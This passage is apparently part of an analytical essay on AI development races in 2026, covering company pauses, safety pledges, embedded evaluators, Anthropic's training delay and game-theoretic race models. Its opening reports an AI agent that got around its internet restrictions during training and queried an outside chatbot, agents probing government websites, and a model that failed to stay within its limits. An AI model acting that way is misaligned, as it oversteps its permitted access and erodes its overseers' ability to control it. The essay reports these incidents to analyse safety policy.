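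OpenAI paused again later that month. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the decision to an agent that got around its internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which the models used tools, until it had better safeguards.

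A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is a repost and not a strong source. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

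This fits "no response", but it's a weak test of whether restraint spreads, because OpenAI held back a model that had misbehaved. A rival whose model had passed its tests would have had no particular reason to do the same. A developer's safety preference would show more clearly if it held back a model it thought was probably safe.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. As Amodei later summarised it, the essay proposed three steps:

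- companies should admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's;
- democratic governments and the industry should govern the pace of AI together;
- the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This is the only step a company can take alone, and it doesn't slow development by itself.

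The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match the commitment on evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh list Hassabis and Musk among the other supporters. They also mention an open letter in which the Pacing the Frontier signatories, more than 1,300 computer scientists, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. A common rule would need such tools, and the proposal did not depend on any one company going first.

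On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His position makes sense if an unsafe model mainly harms the company that releases it, but not if a disaster would ruin everyone.

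Most rivals matched Anthropic in what they said, but Meta did not. A company can endorse an agreement without giving anything up, and according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), putting this one into practice is harder.

The companies also had reasons to speak that had little to do with Amodei's example. Several had just had embarrassing incidents, and researchers leaving Anthropic had publicly warned about the technology. Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already at the front, in which case those companies would lose little, or even profit, by supporting it.

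Anthropic had made a similar pledge in June, to slow down if every rival did too. Tech Trenches described it as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of the rivals would never slow down. The September commitment had no such condition, so Anthropic could be held to it.

### An accord about safety, not speed

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan writes that under the accord, each company should set up four layers of protection. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team makes sure those controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator examines the company from outside, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

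The companies said they were "committed to doing this", but the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also does not limit how fast they develop AI, which may be why Meta could sign two weeks after Zuckerberg's remarks. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still chooses how much computing power to spend on capability research and still gains as much as before from arriving early. A law that made the four layers compulsory would have the same gap, since it would require audits but let the companies set their own speed.

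In Gan's model, the accord can still make AI safer if audits lead labs to do more or better safety research, but labs respond by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit. Gan says the model doesn't measure how well auditing and oversight work. An auditor might slow a company down in a way the model leaves out, for instance by finding a problem that the company must fix before it continues training.

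Audits could also make a later agreement on speed easier to keep, because companies would find it harder to hide their internal capabilities. But rivals would have to learn what the auditor found, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement on speed would probably raise more.

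Six companies accepted the accord's terms on the same day at the government's invitation, so it doesn't show rivals responding to one careful developer. It's closer to a common rule, though a weak one that leaves out the variable that matters most in the race models.

### Letting the evaluators in

The pledges on embedded evaluators are the best case for comparing promises with what followed, because Anthropic made its pledge alone, OpenAI's Altman matched it within hours, and both companies then had to negotiate the details.

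AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed within a week of Amodei's essay, offers a standard for judging the results. Under this standard, evaluators should, for example, have full editorial control over what they write and disclose the terms of their access. They should have no other significant commercial business with the company, and their pay should not depend on what they find.

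Both companies resisted part of this at first. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks say that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over publications because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

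On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

OpenAI took 65 days. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations. The table compares those organisations' terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

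| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like access, and METR publishes the results |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits, which are narrower than it had proposed |
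| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

The arrangements have strengths. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo can publicly describe the limits on its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable.

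Critics focus on the assessors' access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams.

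The terms matter because a small, hurried team can miss a lot. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from conversations with staff than their contracts suggest.

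Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. In his later comments on Amodei's second essay, he writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is providing the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

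So OpenAI responded in part. Within a day it matched Anthropic's promise in a sentence, and more than two months later it put a narrower version into practice. Anthropic's example is only one possible cause. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week, citing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. OpenAI would have had good reasons to bring in evaluators even if Anthropic had never promised to.

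### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is the closest of these episodes to the unilateral restraint in the race models. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

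According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. It will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and for 14 days after training such a model, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable.

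Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

Outsiders can't confirm the delay directly, since they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. Tech Trenches makes this objection, and adds that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. But Tech Trenches also supplies the best evidence that there was a delay. Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there would have exposed the company to legal action.

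The prospectus also gives some reason to doubt that the delay was publicity for the share offering. Anthropic disclosed the delay beforehand as a risk to the business, and emphasised it as an example of safety only afterwards. UA.News reports that the listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion. The share price rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so we can't tell what investors thought of the delay. The delay may have been a real sacrifice even if it helped Anthropic's reputation. The most likely other cause is security, because a company whose model weights are worth stealing has a commercial reason to protect them before it trains a better model.

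No rival had clearly matched the delay by early December. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement in favour of flexible future limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, but this did not match the delay. The Gemini 4 releases came before the essay, although most of them may have come after the prospectus. They are weak evidence about Google's pace because models released in November were trained earlier. A few days is too short a time to conclude with any confidence that there was no response.

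Amodei doesn't rely on rivals following. He asked Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to build its successor, and argued that only a law could make every company comply. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

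According to Gan's formulas, if one of three labs finishes the takeoff period six weeks later than it otherwise would and the others don't react, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 31 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 74 percent. If all three labs finished six weeks later, the risk would fall to about 72 percent. These figures probably overstate the effect of Anthropic's delay, since smaller-scale research continued and the model may not arrive the full six weeks late.

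## Which assumptions decide the answer, and do they fit AI companies?

Under Gan's formulas, a six-week delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by about two percentage points. The size of this effect depends on how much a head start helps, which Gan has to assume. Other race models make similar assumptions about the prize, what developers give up for safety, how far the harm from a disaster spreads, and the players. If one of these assumptions is wrong, a cautious developer may achieve more or less than the model predicts.

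### Is there a finish line?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score takes the whole prize, however small its lead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare essay, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no such decisive win. They write about the United States and China, but much of the argument also applies to companies. They contrast AI competition with the space race, which had a clear winner once somebody stood on the Moon. A country with a better AI system has an advantage only until its rival builds one too, and could make the advantage permanent only by conquering the rival or crippling its AI research. In business, customers can switch between models, and AI products have few of the network effects that protect a market leader.

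Leads also shrink because knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, with little explanation of how it worked. The release alone showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines, which depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

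Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top position on a capability index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. They held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no model since has led for 100 days. A company's lead can last longer than a single model's. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for another 98, so the company was in first place for more than six months. Some new leaders also beat the previous one by less than the index's margin of error.

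With Gan's numbers, a seven-week lead over two rivals who are tied with each other raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 36 percent. The labs still race hard because each weighs that small gain against only its own share of the added danger. The table shows how the race changes if a head start is worth more or less.

| Effect of a month's head start on the odds | Research share of each lab | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
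|---|---|---|---|
| half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| twice the baseline | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Cutting the prize from half of everything at stake to a quarter has almost the same effect as halving the value of a head start.

When a head start matters less, a lab that holds back also keeps a better chance of winning. In the first row, if one lab nearly stopped its capability research and the others didn't react, the risk would fall from 49 to about 37 percent, and the lab would keep about a 10 percent chance of the prize, compared with about 1 percent in the baseline. But rivals wouldn't be more likely to follow its example, because whether they slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize, not on the value of a head start.

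Leaks can also help a cautious leader. If followers progress partly by copying the leader, they slow down too when it slows down or withholds a finished model. This works only if the developer leads alone, since followers could otherwise copy another company's equally good model.

The best argument for a finish line is that AI may automate AI research, as Gan's scenario assumes. In that scenario, research with the same computing power becomes ten times as fast over an 18-month takeoff, so about half of the total progress comes in the last three months. By Gan's formulas, a lab seven weeks behind the leader trails by only about 2 percent of the total distance at the start, but by 35 percent when the leader finishes. A lab seven months behind trails by 75 percent at that point.

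Arbel and Tokson reply that a lead would last only if self-improvement brought exponential returns. They expect returns to diminish because of limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, and think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. In Gan's scenario, too, the lab that is seven weeks behind finishes seven weeks later. If the leader could use those weeks to stop everyone else from finishing, the race has a finish line, and a developer that gives up a short lead may lose everything. If the leader could only sell a better product for a while, a developer would lose much less by waiting. The leads measured so far suggest only this temporary commercial advantage, but they date from a period when people still directed most AI research.

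### Does safety cost speed?

Anthropic's delays in 2026 fit the assumption that safety slows a developer down. But carelessness can also slow a developer down, as it did when OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. These cases show that both effects exist, but not which is larger.

We can add incidents to the 2013 model by assuming that the stoppages they cause cancel a fifth of the speed a team gains by cutting corners. With $\mu=1$, an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, two teams raise their safety level from 0.5 to 0.63, and the risk falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. If one team's enmity is 0.5, the risk falls further, to about 10 percent. Without incidents, the same preference lowers the risk from 50 to 28 percent. So a cautious developer lowers the risk somewhat more when incidents cancel part of the speed gained by cutting corners. If they cancel half of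 it, even teams with an enmity of 1 are completely safe, and the developer's preference makes no difference.

Safety might also win customers. In *To regulate or not*, customers who find out that a team is unsafe stop using its product for that round, and the rival gets the whole market if the rival's product is still acceptable. The table adds this effect to the round earnings from the laboratory game and leaves out setbacks and the final prize.

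| Chance of exposure | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Whatever its rival does, a team does better by being unsafe below about 43 percent and by being safe above about 58 percent. In between, each team does best by doing the opposite of its rival, because a safe team gains customers from its rival only when people expose the rival as careless. Caution is then a strategic substitute, meaning that one developer's caution weakens the other's commercial reason to be careful.

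Exposure also deters only teams that care about sales before the final prize. An exposed team loses one round of sales but keeps its progress, so it still wins by being fast if the final prize is large and close. The paper leaves to later work whether repeated exposure could delay the technology itself.

There is little evidence that customers reward the kind of safety these models describe. Arbel and Tokson point out that users care about reliability as well as intelligence, cost and speed. But users can notice unreliability in daily use, while they mostly can't see precautions against a rare catastrophe.

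### Who pays for a disaster?

The accidents of 2026 mostly harmed the companies that caused them and the organisations their AI models attacked, so race models with private risk fit these accidents better. Race models with shared risk fit the catastrophe that worries advocates of pacing, because a loss of control over a far more capable system could harm everyone.

Developers have more reason to be careful when only the one that causes a disaster suffers the loss. In the two-developer example with a prize of 100, suppose a disaster also causes an extra loss. For a developer to be careful against a fast rival, that loss must be above 200 if both developers suffer it, but only above 67 if the developer that caused the disaster suffers it alone. When the loss is shared, a careful developer still suffers from the disasters its fast rival causes, so being careful reduces its expected loss by less.

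Gan finds a large effect too. If each lab counted all the hazard its research adds, instead of a third of it, labs would spend about 3 percent of their computing power on capability research instead of 50 percent. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent, even though the labs would still be competing for the prize. In *To regulate or not*, sharing the damage likewise makes each player more willing to take risks when the race is long.

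Who bears the losses from a disaster has less influence on how a rival responds to restraint. In the earlier example, where two firms divide their resources between speed and safety, we can compare a disaster in which both firms lose 1 with one in which only the firm responsible does. In each case, one firm commits to halving the resources it puts into speed.

| Who pays for a disaster | Spending on speed before | Rival's spending afterwards | Risk before | Risk afterwards | Restrained firm's payoff |
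|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both firms | 20% | 15.5% | 20% | 13% | rises from 0.20 to 0.22 |
| only the firm responsible | 16.7% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 11.7% | falls from 0.33 to 0.32 |

The rival slows down whether a disaster harms both firms or only the one that causes it, because it needs less speed to beat a slower competitor. But if a disaster harms only the firm that causes it, the rival's extra care doesn't protect the restrained firm. A company that expects mostly this kind of accident therefore has less to gain for itself from a large commitment. A company that cares about disasters no matter who causes them still has a reason to make that commitment.

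### Is a company a single player?

Race models give each developer one set of preferences, but founders, staff and investors want different things. Suppose a company weighs their interests by their influence. In the two-developer example, suppose also that the founders count a disaster as an extra loss of 500 and the investors count no extra loss. If the founders have half the influence, the company acts as though the extra loss were 250, so it is careful even against a fast rival. If new investors reduce the founders' influence to a fifth, the company acts as though the extra loss were 100. It is then careful only if it is at least 22 percent confident that its rival will be careful too.

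A company can therefore become less cautious even if none of its members has changed their mind. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes this a practical concern, though the listing's effect on the company's decisions is not yet known. Staff can push for more caution by threatening to resign, and recruits can do so by refusing to join. Staff can also leave and found another company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, but that adds a competitor.

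Companies may not calculate their best responses. In the laboratory race, people tended to copy their opponent's last move. If executives do the same, one developer's caution or recklessness will spread further than an equilibrium calculation predicts.

Governments influence what developers expect of each other. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has argued that in military AI "speed wins". Arbel and Tokson call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. They add that labs can use the idea of a race as an excuse to neglect safety.

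Such talk can do harm in an assurance game. In the earlier example, talk that reduced a developer's confidence in its rival from 70 to 60 percent would start a race that neither side wanted.

### Rivals outside the rule

A common rule may not bind every developer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14.

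Foreign competition is therefore more of a problem for a common rule than for one developer's restraint. If a single American lab delays a model by six weeks, another American lab is usually close enough to take its place, so the country's lead over China hardly changes. A rule that slowed all American labs would use up that lead. Gan's best common rule would lengthen the takeoff period by 51 months, and even the version limited to 12 months would cause a delay longer than the average gap with China.

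How long a rule could last also depends on how much foreign developers copy. Suppose Chinese and American developers were advancing at the same speed before an American rule halved the speed of every American lab. The table shows when the Chinese developers would catch up.

| American lead | If Chinese developers copy nothing | If half their progress comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
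| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

In the last column, Chinese developers slow to three quarters of their speed because they have less to copy. Leaks shrink a lead but also make it last longer once the leader slows down.

Many of the rivals release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these were four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, or six months under a stricter comparison. The average between 2023 and October 2025 was about three months. The real gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

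The gap in cyber capabilities is similar. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the same model to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The two institutes used different tests, so comparing their results can't show whether the gap is closing.

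A follower can do harm before it catches up with the leader. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 per attack. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this kind of danger, which grows as followers advance and can't be removed by a leader's restraint.

Even a domestic rule may not cover these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently leaves out open-source ones. An American company that accepted these reviews could lose customers to a downloadable Chinese model that had not been reviewed.
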